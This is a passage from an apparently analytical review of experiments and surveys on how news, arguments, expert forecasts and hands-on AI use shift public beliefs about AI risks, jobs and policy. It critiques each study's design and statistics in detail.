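Even these totals are less reliable than they look, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article page. The control group had no article, so this rule could not remove anyone from it. It ended up with 1,330 people, while the other two groups had 829 and 877. If the three groups started out the same size, more than a third of the treated participants are missing, and people who skip a 400-word article about AI may well view AI differently from those who read it.

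Shorter texts seem to have less effect. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* tested single sentences, one about AI solving the world's problems and one about AI possibly ending humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% after the first, 55% after the second and 58% with neither. Adding pictures of menacing movie robots made no difference.

### Changing one ingredient at a time

Researchers can learn which part of a text matters by testing two versions that differ in only one respect. Critics of AI coverage have long objected to anthropomorphic language, which describes AI systems as if they had human abilities or feelings. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) sort the possible harms of treating AI as human-like into twenty-one concerns. They note that even the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents the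 system as a speaker.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' views of it. Between January and May 2026, participants answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of seven or eight pages of news and explanatory articles. Half of the main packets used anthropomorphic language. The other half covered the same material without it, replacing "how they think and make the decisions they do" with "the mechanisms behind them". The packets were about either language models or the systems that recommend videos and products.

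The analysis used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 5 in favor of no effect means the results were five times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it had an effect of the kind the researchers specified in advance. When Hou and colleagues combined the two technologies, the data favored no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control of AI and views of its impact on society. The result for the other outcome, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive.

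This is better evidence of no effect than a nonsignificant p-value would be, but it covers only one reading session. People hear AI described in human terms every day, and an effect that builds up over years would not show up in a 38-minute study.

A fifth group of 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet about catastrophic risks. Afterward, they viewed AI's impact on society much more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for the change in views on societal impact is stronger because participants answered the same question before and after reading, while the questions on safety testing differed, which could explain some of that change. The results on loss of control were inconclusive, even though this group had read about catastrophe.

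Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. Their results support this for anthropomorphic wording, but not for style in general. The Doomsday packet differed from the others in both its facts and its alarming tone, so separating the effects of the two would require a calm version of the same warnings.

Researchers can also vary the source that a message cites. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) surveyed 2,142 Americans for *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, and some of them read a paragraph about AI and the environment. The positive version described how AI could cut energy use in buildings, and the negative version compared AI's possible electricity use with that of whole countries. Each version had two nearly identical forms, one citing a scientific study or analysis and the other citing a news article.

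The source made almost no difference. In the 2018 inflation experiment, a newspaper article had about half the effect of an official statement, but that experiment did not cleanly separate the effect of the source from that of the content. Brodeur and colleagues came close to doing so, and their result suggests that the article's content could have been the reason for its smaller effect. However, they referred only to "a recent news article", and naming a newspaper that readers distrust might have had more effect.

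On a scale from −100 to 100, the control group rated AI's effect on the environment at 8.5 on average. The positive paragraphs raised the average rating by 20.5 points, and the negative ones lowered it by 29.4.

The paragraphs contained many numbers, such as an 8% cut in energy use and 29.2 terawatt-hours of electricity, but none of them corresponds to a point on that scale. Participants also rated the paragraphs themselves on the same scale, placing the positive ones above 70 and the negative ones below −70 on average. Treating these ratings as signals and the control group's average as the prior gives learning rates of at most 0.33 and 0.37. Those rates would be misleading, because someone can agree with every word of a paragraph about AI's electricity use, which covers only one side, and still think AI does more good than harm to the environment.

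The effects on policy preferences also show that the paragraphs did more than change this one belief. If they had affected policy preferences only through the belief, the paragraphs that changed it more should generally have changed those preferences more. The negative paragraphs had the larger effect on the belief, yet they lowered support for subsidizing AI-controlled heating and cooling by only 6.3 points, while the positive ones raised it by 15.4. This is probably because the positive paragraphs were about energy use in buildings, which is what the subsidy targets. The negative paragraphs also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points, although they dealt only with energy and emissions.

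### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics argue that talk of AI destroying humanity distracts from harms it already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this distraction hypothesis in three experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

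Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that each group's headlines would differ in content but not in style. A control group saw no headlines.

In Study 1, the researchers asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm, but they came to think this question combined several things. In Study 2, they therefore asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. They used all three measures in Study 3. The table shows the effects of the existential headlines compared with no headlines. The adjusted p-values account for the number of hypotheses tested.

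| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
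| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Only one of the seven results for immediate risks suggests that the headlines distracted people from those risks. Perceived impact fell by 0.42 points in Study 2, but the fall just missed significance after adjustment and did not recur in Study 3.

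Hoes and Gilardi conclude in their results that they "do not find consistent evidence" of distraction. The title of their article is firmer, and the University of Zurich went further, announcing in its press release the first systematic data showing that awareness of present threats persists despite apocalyptic warnings. Whether the firmer wording is justified depends on how precise the studies were.

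Study 3 was reasonably precise. The 90% intervals calculated from its p-values run from about −0.13 to 0.35 for the effect on perceived impact and from about −0.14 to 0.28 for the effect on likelihood. On a ten-point scale, these intervals rule out all but a very small fall in concern. If Study 3 were the only evidence, "no distraction" would be a fair summary for these ratings.

Describing the results as "inconsistent" makes Study 2 seem easier to dismiss than it is. Its result for impact differs from Study 3's by 0.53 points, at least two and a half times the standard error of that difference. Chance could still explain the difference, because this pair of results stands out from many possible comparisons. But the studies also differed in ways that might matter. Half of Study 2's participants were British, and participants in Study 2 rated a randomly chosen statement, while those in Study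 3 rated all of them.

The second difference points to a problem with testing distraction by survey. Someone who has been thinking about extinction may have stopped thinking about biased algorithms, but a question about biased algorithms reminds them of it. Ratings can therefore show whether people still consider a harm serious when a researcher mentions it, but not whether they would have thought of it themselves. A better test would be to ask an open question, before any ratings, about which problems with AI the government should deal with first.

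Participants also thought existential risks less likely than immediate ones, but rated their impact, if they happened, as about the same. This is odd, because few people can really believe that a catastrophe for humanity would be no worse than biased software. The scale stopped at 10, which left little room to rate a catastrophe as much worse.

Many critics also make a claim about institutions. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies respond to the threat of regulation by flooding public debate with potential future risks. This could be true even if no reader became less worried about present harms, because parliamentary committees have limited time. Testing it would require data on hearings, budgets and laws, which a survey of the public can't provide.

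### Wanting a policy and signing a petition

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested political speeches instead of news. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Most participants read a short statement by an invented politician about automation and AI. In the optimistic version, the politician expected new jobs and promised to promote the technology. In the pessimistic version, the politician expected fewer jobs and lower wages and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined both, and a control group read nothing.

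Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and gave their reasons. They could also choose to sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the three statements, or decline to sign any. In the control group, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how the statements changed these shares, in percentage points.

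| Outcome | Optimistic statement | Balanced statement | Pessimistic statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 (not significant) |

The statements had the expected effects on policy demand but surprising effects on petition signing. The balanced statement made people more likely to want intervention but less likely to sign a petition. The pessimistic statement had the largest effect on policy demand but no clear effect on signing.

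The small shift in opinion partly explains the small estimated effect on petition signing. The pessimistic statement persuaded a net 6.7% of people that politicians should act. If wanting action made a person 15 percentage points more likely to sign a petition, signing would rise by only about 1 point (6.7 × 0.15), which is close to what Battiston and colleagues estimated. Their margin of error was about 2.5 points, so the experiment could not have distinguished such an effect from zero. The result for the pessimistic statement is therefore compatible with an ordinary link between opinion and action. People who can be persuaded by a single paragraph probably didn't feel strongly about the subject.

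The balanced statement needs another explanation because it had the opposite effect on signing. It reduced willingness to sign the optimistic petition by 3.4 points and did not significantly increase willingness to sign the balanced one. The researchers suggest that people were uncertain about who will gain and lose from AI, and they found that the drop in signing came mainly from people who had no clear opinion beforehand. People who have just read good arguments on both sides may want the government to deal with the problem but be unsure which petition is right.

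Each statement included the politician's promise to take action, which may also have made readers feel that someone was already handling the issue. An article with the same arguments but no promise would test this.

Another possibility is that fear of AI discourages people from politics altogether. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* describes research at universities in Vienna and Munich that found that people who see AI as destroying jobs become less satisfied with democracy and take less part in political debates about technology. But this explanation fits the petition results poorly. If it were right, the pessimistic statement should have reduced signing the most, yet it was the only statement that didn't reduce signing.

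The petitions were real, but the table shows effects on what people said they would do. About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign, but only 320 people, around 3%, did. The survey company made the researchers put the link at the end of the questionnaire, which probably reduced the number of signatures. Change.org signatures could not be matched to survey groups, so nobody knows whether any statement changed how many people signed.

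Results on specific policies raise a further doubt about the control group. Participants could select any number of policies from a list of nine. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education. Optimism about AI seems unlikely to make people want more redistribution. More likely, reading any political statement got people thinking about policy, so they ticked more boxes. A control group that read a speech on another subject would have shown how much of the effect this explains.

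### Messages without a party

Battiston and colleagues also found that the statements brought people's views closer together. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who were initially pessimistic, while the balanced and pessimistic statements raised concern about job losses mostly among people who were initially optimistic. The researchers suggest that this convergence may explain why politicians had said so little about AI, since parties look for issues that divide voters in their favor.

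That explanation may already be out of date. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Democrats and Republicans viewed AI companies about equally favorably in 2024, but that by May 2026 Democrats had become much more negative and Republicans more positive. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which beliefs about AI's economic effects tended to follow existing political divides in North America.

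However, the public doesn't yet see either party as clearly better at handling AI. In a 2026 survey covered by ScienceBlog, 24% of Americans thought Kamala Harris and Donald Trump would have handled AI regulation about equally well, compared with 7% for immigration.

The invented politicians in the 2024 experiment belonged to no party, so readers had to judge the arguments without party cues. Voters who hear the same speech from a leader they support or despise have another reason to accept or reject it, so the two sides' views could diverge. Adding a party label to half of the statements would test this. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a related trial with fieldwork from August to November 2026, asks participants to think about AI from the standpoint of different parts of their identity, then to divide $100 among four organizations. Its registry entry has no results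 yet.

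## Experiments on the probability of an AI catastrophe

The headline experiments asked people to rate how capable AI was of causing a catastrophe. A rating of 4 out of 5 can't be compared directly with an expert forecast, so other researchers have asked people for the probability of a catastrophe, which experts also estimate.

Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are nearly impossible to check. If no catastrophe happens, that is consistent with both a 5% estimate and a 40% estimate, and if one does happen, there may be no survivors to compare the two. Experimenters therefore can't tell whether a piece of information made people's estimates more accurate. They can only measure whether the estimates changed, and people can change their answers without changing what they think about AI.

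One cause is that some people answer 50% to mean "I don't know." Suppose 20% of a sample do this and everyone else averages 5%, for an overall average of 14%. If a short text then makes half of the people who answered 50% confident enough to say 5%, the average drops to 9.5%, although nobody has become less worried.

### Two percent or one in 30 million

How researchers ask the question can matter far more. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, described an extreme case in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The institute surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. It then showed the same people eight or ten events with known probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying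 from lightning, and asked them to give their estimate as "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million.

The second answer is 600,000 times smaller than the first, though the participants had learned nothing about AI in between. To justify such a change, a Bayesian would need evidence about 600,000 times more likely in a world where AI doesn't cause extinction than in one where it does. Yet the median fell by only 2 percentage points, which would look like a small change in a table of results.

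When the researchers removed the smallest of the example probabilities, several people chose the lowest one that remained. They may have been trying to say "very unlikely" using the examples the survey offered. Karger also recalled a podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as optimistic about the risk of extinction from AI and put the chance at about 15%.

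These results don't show which answer is closer to the truth. Examples might push people toward tiny numbers, or they might help people who have no feel for small probabilities. Karger asked the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million, then revised the guess to one in 70,000 after hearing the lightning figure. The correct answer is about one in 50,000.

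One good revision proves little, so the institute has begun to run the same test on many people and many rare events with known frequencies. Researchers would still have to assume that the format that works best for stings also works best for extinction, which has no past cases to count.

### Ten arguments and one about music

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, from the research group AI Impacts, reports a poll of about 570 Americans that its author calls "small and scrappy". Participants first estimated the probability that very advanced AI, if developed, would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

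In the main round of 500 people, 65% gave the same answer twice, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average answer rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If those who changed their answer had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. The direction of the changes is therefore weak evidence that the arguments raised estimates.

One of the eleven arguments was a control. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it was only an argument that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Two of the ten real arguments did worse than the control at raising estimates, and only two were rated more compelling.

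The text may have scored high for compellingness because readers found it a convincing argument about music. The effect on probabilities is more of a problem, because the 1.3-point rise is measured against people's own earlier answers instead of against the control group. With about 45 people per argument, the poll can't measure the difference from the control precisely. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error on the difference between one argument and the control would be about 6 points, and pooling all ten real arguments would only reduce it to about 5.

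The same caution applies to the ranking of the arguments. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people building catastrophic tools or events moving too fast, raised estimates most. Arguments about AI as a rival species or a competing agent came next.

The answer format affected both people's initial estimates and how much they changed them. Participants used a slider, a text box or buttons for ranges such as 5–25%. People with sliders changed their answers much more in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. People with buttons gave substantially lower initial estimates. Nathan Young, who helped run the poll, thinks that buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable, much as the lightning example may have done. With buttons, researchers also have to pick a number to represent each range. The midpoint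 of 5–25% is 15%, while the geometric mean, which is closer to what AI Impacts used, is 11%.

The most surprising result came from the first round, in which AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates and 7 raised them, often after rating the argument as fairly compelling. In later rounds without counterarguments, more people raised their estimates than lowered them. AI Impacts did not randomly assign participants to these versions. But if moves in both directions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as the first round's would occur about 1% of the time, so luck is a poor explanation for that result.

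Readers may have found the counterarguments stronger, or may have concluded that the argument had failed simply because counterarguments existed. A commenter on the post suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, which would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, testing an argument on its own probably overstates its effect in a debate, where someone would respond to it.

### Why citing experts at 5% can lower estimates

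The argument from expert opinion did worst, although advocates use it often. Participants read that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction. The same commenter noticed that most participants had started with estimates above 5%. The average estimate across the survey was 24% and the median was 11%.

With a learning rate of 0.2, the updating formula gives:

starting at 24%: 0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 5 = 20.2%

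starting at 11%: 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 5 = 9.8%

starting at 1%: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8%

If people treat the 5% figure as an estimate to move toward, only those who start below it should raise their own estimates. An advocate who quotes the figure to alarm people would then reassure most of this audience. AI Impacts published its data, so anyone can check whether the people who lowered their estimates started high, though the check would be crude because only about 45 people read this argument.

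The word "substantial" works in the opposite direction, since a reader who remembers it but forgets the number might raise their estimate. The question also covered disempowerment, while the 5% was for extinction, so someone could fully accept the expert figure and still answer 24%.

The choice of statistic can also determine whether someone's estimate rises or falls. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Both figures are accurate, but at a learning rate of 0.2, someone who starts at 11% would move down to 9.8% after seeing the median and up to 12.0% after seeing the mean.

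No published experiment since 2025 appears to have randomly assigned some participants to see an expert's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe and others to see a different estimate or none. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) comes closest. In it, people with training or work experience in machine learning rated their agreement with statements about AI before and after a short reading. The various readings did not significantly change their answers. This is weak evidence about how the public responds to a forecast, because the participants already knew the field and rated their agreement instead of giving probabilities.

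### An evening at Harvard

Pre/post studies report larger changes. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to Soares in a conversation of about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered matching surveys before and after.

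The surveys asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 raised them. The table groups the results by how much people said they had known about the subject before that day, and omits the one person who had heard nothing.

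| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This resembles the inflation results, in which people who already followed the subject had less to learn. The four groups also started from similar estimates, so the experts had room to raise theirs. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People surprised by the talk might well have underrated how much they had known before it, which would produce some of the same pattern. The fall among experts comes from two people.

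Participants chose among seven ranges, and the researchers counted each as its midpoint. The nine newcomers who changed their answer went up by an average of 20 points, which is exactly the difference between neighboring ranges in the middle of the scale. Some of them may have gone from "roughly a coin flip" to the next range, "more likely than not". If they first chose the coin flip because they had no idea, the talk gave them an opinion where they had none. The ranges also explain why the reported median rose from 50% to 70% when the average rose by 6 points, since the median only had to move up one range.

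Kestin and Soares calculate that the data are 3,734 times more likely under the best-fitting hypothesis than if moves up and down had been equally likely. This ratio slightly overstates the support for the hypothesis, because they fitted it to the same data, but chance is still a very poor explanation. Social pressure, however, would produce the same ratio as persuasion. Anonymous polling reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it, and the audience answered the same questions again after an hour with a speaker who plainly thought the risk was high.

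The study also had no control group, such as people who heard an equally grim talk on another subject, so fear could explain part of the rise. But an hour is too short for outside news to matter much, and careless answers alone would not raise the average, because errors go both ways. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, perhaps because some had left unimpressed, but those 40 would have had to lower their estimates by about 14 points on average to cancel out the rise.

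The makeup of the audience is a bigger obstacle to applying the result elsewhere. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 participants agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who choose to attend an evening talk may trust the speaker more than the public would. They may also have heard much of the case already, so their views may change less. The study can't show which effect is larger.

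Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about extinction from AI, so he was evaluating a talk that promoted his own cause and book. Kestin had moderated the event. Their paper lists most of these limitations, but its conclusion still attributes the shifts to the event.

### Videos and articles

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys from around the start of 2023, each with 50 American or Dutch participants. Participants watched a video or read an article about AI's dangers, such as a CNN segment featuring Stephen Hawking's warning or a 500-word piece in Vox. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it by 4.8 percentage points more than articles did.

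The rise of 6.8 points is about five times the rise AI Impacts found. Videos with famous speakers may persuade better than a paragraph of text, and in 2023 fewer people had heard the case before. But these surveys had no control group, so nobody can say how much of the 6.8 points would have appeared after an unrelated video.

The observatory also asked people to rank events that might cause human extinction. It counted a participant's awareness as raised if AI moved up the list or newly appeared on it, and counted any other result as no effect. By this measure, between 26% and 64% of participants became more aware, depending on the video or article. Because the measure ignores falls, it will show an effect even when people's answers change at random. Applied to AI Impacts' main round, it would give 20%, although the share of people who went up exceeded the share who went down by 5 points.

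The observatory campaigns to reduce existential risks and considers it "imperative to educate the public" about those from AI. It wanted to know which media items worked best, and comparing videos with articles is a reasonable way to find out, provided the groups were alike.

### Scoring a belief that nobody can check

Experimenters can't reward honest answers about extinction by paying people according to whether it happens, but they can pay immediately based on other people's answers. Lehmann (2024) reviews more than 25 schemes of this kind in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*.

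The simplest method pays people for giving the same answer as someone else, which encourages them to leave out anything that others are unlikely to know. For example, if two players must match labels for a photo of an Iberian lynx, the one who recognizes the species does better to write "lynx" than "Iberian lynx".

In reciprocal scoring, forecasters predict the median forecast of a separate group. One version of the payment is:

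payment = 1 − (answer − other group's median)²

If forecasters expect the other group to think hard and get close to the truth, their best strategy is to do the same. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Reciprocal Scoring* with 1,284 people, who forecast outcomes such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases about four weeks ahead. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first competed for prizes based on what happened, the second competed for prizes based on how close their forecasts came to those of a panel of "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments), and the third was entered in a random prize draw.

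On the main measure, participants under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as those scored against real outcomes. Their median scores were −0.52 and −0.53 respectively, where lower is more accurate, compared with −0.34 for the unscored group. On a second measure, which used participants' whole range of predictions, the reciprocal scoring group was slightly less accurate than the real outcomes group (−0.51 against −0.61) but still more accurate than the unscored group.

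Lehmann points out that these participants were predicting the answers of people they probably considered better forecasters than themselves. Two groups of equals predicting each other might put in less effort. Karger and colleagues give an example in which three forecasters estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century and win only if they agree. They could all do serious modeling and answer 500 million, or all answer zero without doing any work, and in both cases none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. In theory, including at least one forecaster whom everyone expects to work hard prevents the group from settling on zero.

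In another scheme, the Bayesian truth serum, participants give their own answer and predict how others will answer. They earn more for answers that prove more common than participants predicted. Truthful answers maximize the payment only if everyone else is truthful and several other assumptions hold. Few participants could follow the calculation, so researchers usually tell them that truthful answers earn the most.

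Telling participants that truthful answers earn more seems to make their answers more truthful by itself. In one experiment that Lehmann describes, people who faced a real choice gave away 44% of their earnings. People answering hypothetically said they would give 77%, but those told that truthful answers earned more said 47%. However, the assurance may be false, and participants who discover this could stop believing researchers. Lehmann concludes that evidence for the payment schemes themselves is too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet.

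In an information-provision experiment, reciprocal scoring can also reward participants for repeating the information they are shown. Suppose researchers pay participants for matching an expert panel and then show them that the panel's median is 5%. Everyone should then answer 5%, whatever they believe, and the learning rate will be close to 1. Scoring participants against each other is little better, because someone who still believes 20% may expect the others to have copied the 5%. The method is safer for collecting priors than for measuring how beliefs change.

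Asking participants to predict the experts' forecast before showing it to them also reveals whether it will be news to them. Armantier and colleagues did this with inflation. Even people committed to a view can be wrong about what others think. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of it.

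## Learning what AI can do from demonstrations and use

People can also learn about AI by watching it work or using it themselves. This might change beliefs more than a forecast or an argument does, because people don't have to take an expert's word for it. A clean test would show a capability to one group and describe the same capability to another. For example, one group could watch a language model draft a contract while the other reads that it can.

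In a master's thesis, Manschein (2023) tested how exposure to AI affects political attitudes. Of 752 participants, 199 chatted freely with ChatGPT, 226 watched a video about generative AI, and 327 did neither. Exposure increased some populist attitudes and had no effect on support for redistribution. These results provide little evidence about beliefs about AI itself. The uneven group sizes are also a concern, because they could mean that many people quit when asked to use ChatGPT.

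### Watching AI do your own work

Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anelli and co-authors (2025) showed workers videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for redistribution. Battiston and colleagues don't say whether support rose or fell. The videos seem to have changed workers' views on restraining the technology, but not on compensating people who lose out.

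The political statements that Battiston and colleagues tested did not change how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs to automation or AI. The videos may have worked better because they were about the viewer's own work rather than the whole economy, and not because seeing works better than being told. If so, a sentence saying "AI can now do the task you do most" might have worked as well as the video.

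Another experiment suggests the choice of task matters. Researchers gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those who used it took 40% less time and produced better work, and their concern and excitement about AI both rose temporarily.

### Half an hour with ChatGPT

*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports a July 2023 experiment in which 1,041 working-age adults in the UK who already had ChatGPT accounts did more general office tasks. They improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answered questions about a difficult text. The researchers encouraged a randomly chosen 504 to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. The survey took about 28 minutes.

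People who used ChatGPT were no more likely to expect to lose their jobs within five years to AI or to a person with better technological skills. They were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial to themselves and in general, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it.

Getting help with an email from AI provides little evidence about whether AI endangers humanity. Some participants may have expected AI to be more sinister before they tried it. Others may just have been grateful for help with demanding work, especially since the best performers in each group earned a bonus. Giving the control group a different useful tool, such as a search engine, would have helped separate these explanations.

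The result on job loss is uncertain. Only about a tenth of participants thought they were likely to lose their job to someone with better skills. With groups of this size, the margin of error on the difference between them is nearly 4 points, so the study could easily have missed a rise from 10% to 13%. The difference also ran in opposite directions for women and men. Among women, 13% of the control group and 7% of the ChatGPT group expected to lose their job this way, compared with 8% and 10% among men.

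ChatGPT users also became more supportive of government training programs, although they felt no more at risk themselves. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that these users expected to benefit from AI but worried about other workers. If so, a study that measured only people's fears for their own jobs would miss one way using AI affects policy preferences.

### An algorithm for a boss

People also experience AI when it makes decisions about them. In February 2023, researchers invited 2,375 American workers on Mechanical Turk to a three-wave field experiment, and 1,502 completed the last wave. In the first wave, workers said whether they supported using algorithms instead of people to decide such things as where to send police patrols, whom to release on parole and who should get food stamps.

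Three days later, the workers learned whether they had been chosen for a $3 task they wanted or a $1 task they didn't. Some were told that an algorithm had made the decision, and others that a member of staff had. The researchers had actually assigned both the outcome and the supposed decision maker at random. Everyone did the same work, reading eight expert comments and rating their tone. Some workers read mostly positive comments about AI, some read mostly negative ones, and others read comments about fashion. Four to seven days after that, the researchers posed as an unrelated employer and asked the policy questions again.

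Having an algorithm as a boss did not change workers' policy views, whether or not they got the task they wanted. Yet they were less satisfied with the assignment and put less effort into the work, so they had noticed the algorithm. Reading positive comments about AI raised support for algorithms by about 0.044 on the researchers' scale. The largest estimated effect of the algorithmic boss was 0.010, with a 95% confidence interval reaching only about 0.025, which rules out an effect as large as that of the comments.

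Several checks suggest that the comments changed what people thought about AI. The tone of the fashion comments made no difference, so a cheerful mood probably does not explain the effect. Views on unrelated policies, such as background checks for gun buyers, did not change. Workers skeptical of algorithms became more favorable after reading positive comments, which would be unlikely if people accepted only information that suits them. Negative comments had little effect on skeptics, who may already have known the objections.

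Positive comments made people 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction, and negative comments made them 8 points less likely. Neither had much effect on support for using algorithms in parole decisions, the policy with the least support to begin with.

The workers saw a single decision and couldn't judge whether it was a good one, so they learned almost nothing about how well algorithms decide. The comments dealt directly with accuracy and racial bias, so a worker who ignored the boss and paid attention to the comments was responding sensibly to the evidence. The result therefore doesn't show that being told about AI generally works better than experiencing it. Expert opinion also changed beliefs in Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The Adoption of ChatGPT*, surveyed 100,000 workers and told some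 of them what experts thought ChatGPT could do in their jobs.

### Why heavier users are more afraid

Large surveys seem to contradict the British finding that using ChatGPT does not make people fear for their jobs. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed 25,146 US workers in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, workers estimated a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. The average was 25% among people who used it at work and 18% among those who didn't. Users' estimates were 3.2 percentage points higher for every ten extra hours of use per week.

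These averages don't describe a typical worker, since 53% of non-users and 40% of users put the chance below 5%. Non-users answered this question only in the March 2026 wave, so the comparison with them uses much less than the full sample. Earlier waves that had the question included it only for users.

Hartley and colleagues think workers learn from using AI that it could replace them. They found no clear sign that workers in more exposed occupations were losing their jobs at higher rates, so the fear probably doesn't come from widespread layoffs. The tasks people use AI for also fit this explanation. Among users with above-average fear, 17% used AI for programming, compared with 13% of less fearful users, and 34% used it for writing, compared with 49%. Someone who watches AI write working code may well reach a different conclusion about whether it could replace them than someone who uses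 it to polish a memo.

But the researchers did not assign these workers to use AI for more hours. AI may be most useful in the jobs it is most likely to replace, in which case the job explains both the use and the fear. The researchers compared people within broad occupational groups, but a group such as "computer and mathematical occupations" contains very different jobs. Fear could also lead workers to use AI more to keep up. And companies that push their staff to use AI may also talk about cutting jobs.

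Other surveys show how much the correlation depends on the question. EIG's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion* found that workers who don't use AI were 31 percentage points more likely than users to call it a threat to jobs in general. *What is Work For?* (2026) found that in Denmark, and especially in India, workers who used AI saw a greater risk to their own jobs but less of a threat to society. People can believe without contradiction that AI threatens their own job but is good for everyone else. Still, these surveys can't show whether using AI produced either belief.

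The British experiment doesn't settle whether using AI raises the perceived chance of job loss. Even if the whole American correlation were causal, an extra half hour of use a week would raise that perceived chance by only about 0.16 points, and the British participants used ChatGPT for half an hour only once. The experiment was too small to detect such a change. Randomly giving some workers access to AI for several months would be a much better test.

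### Judging AI as if it were a person

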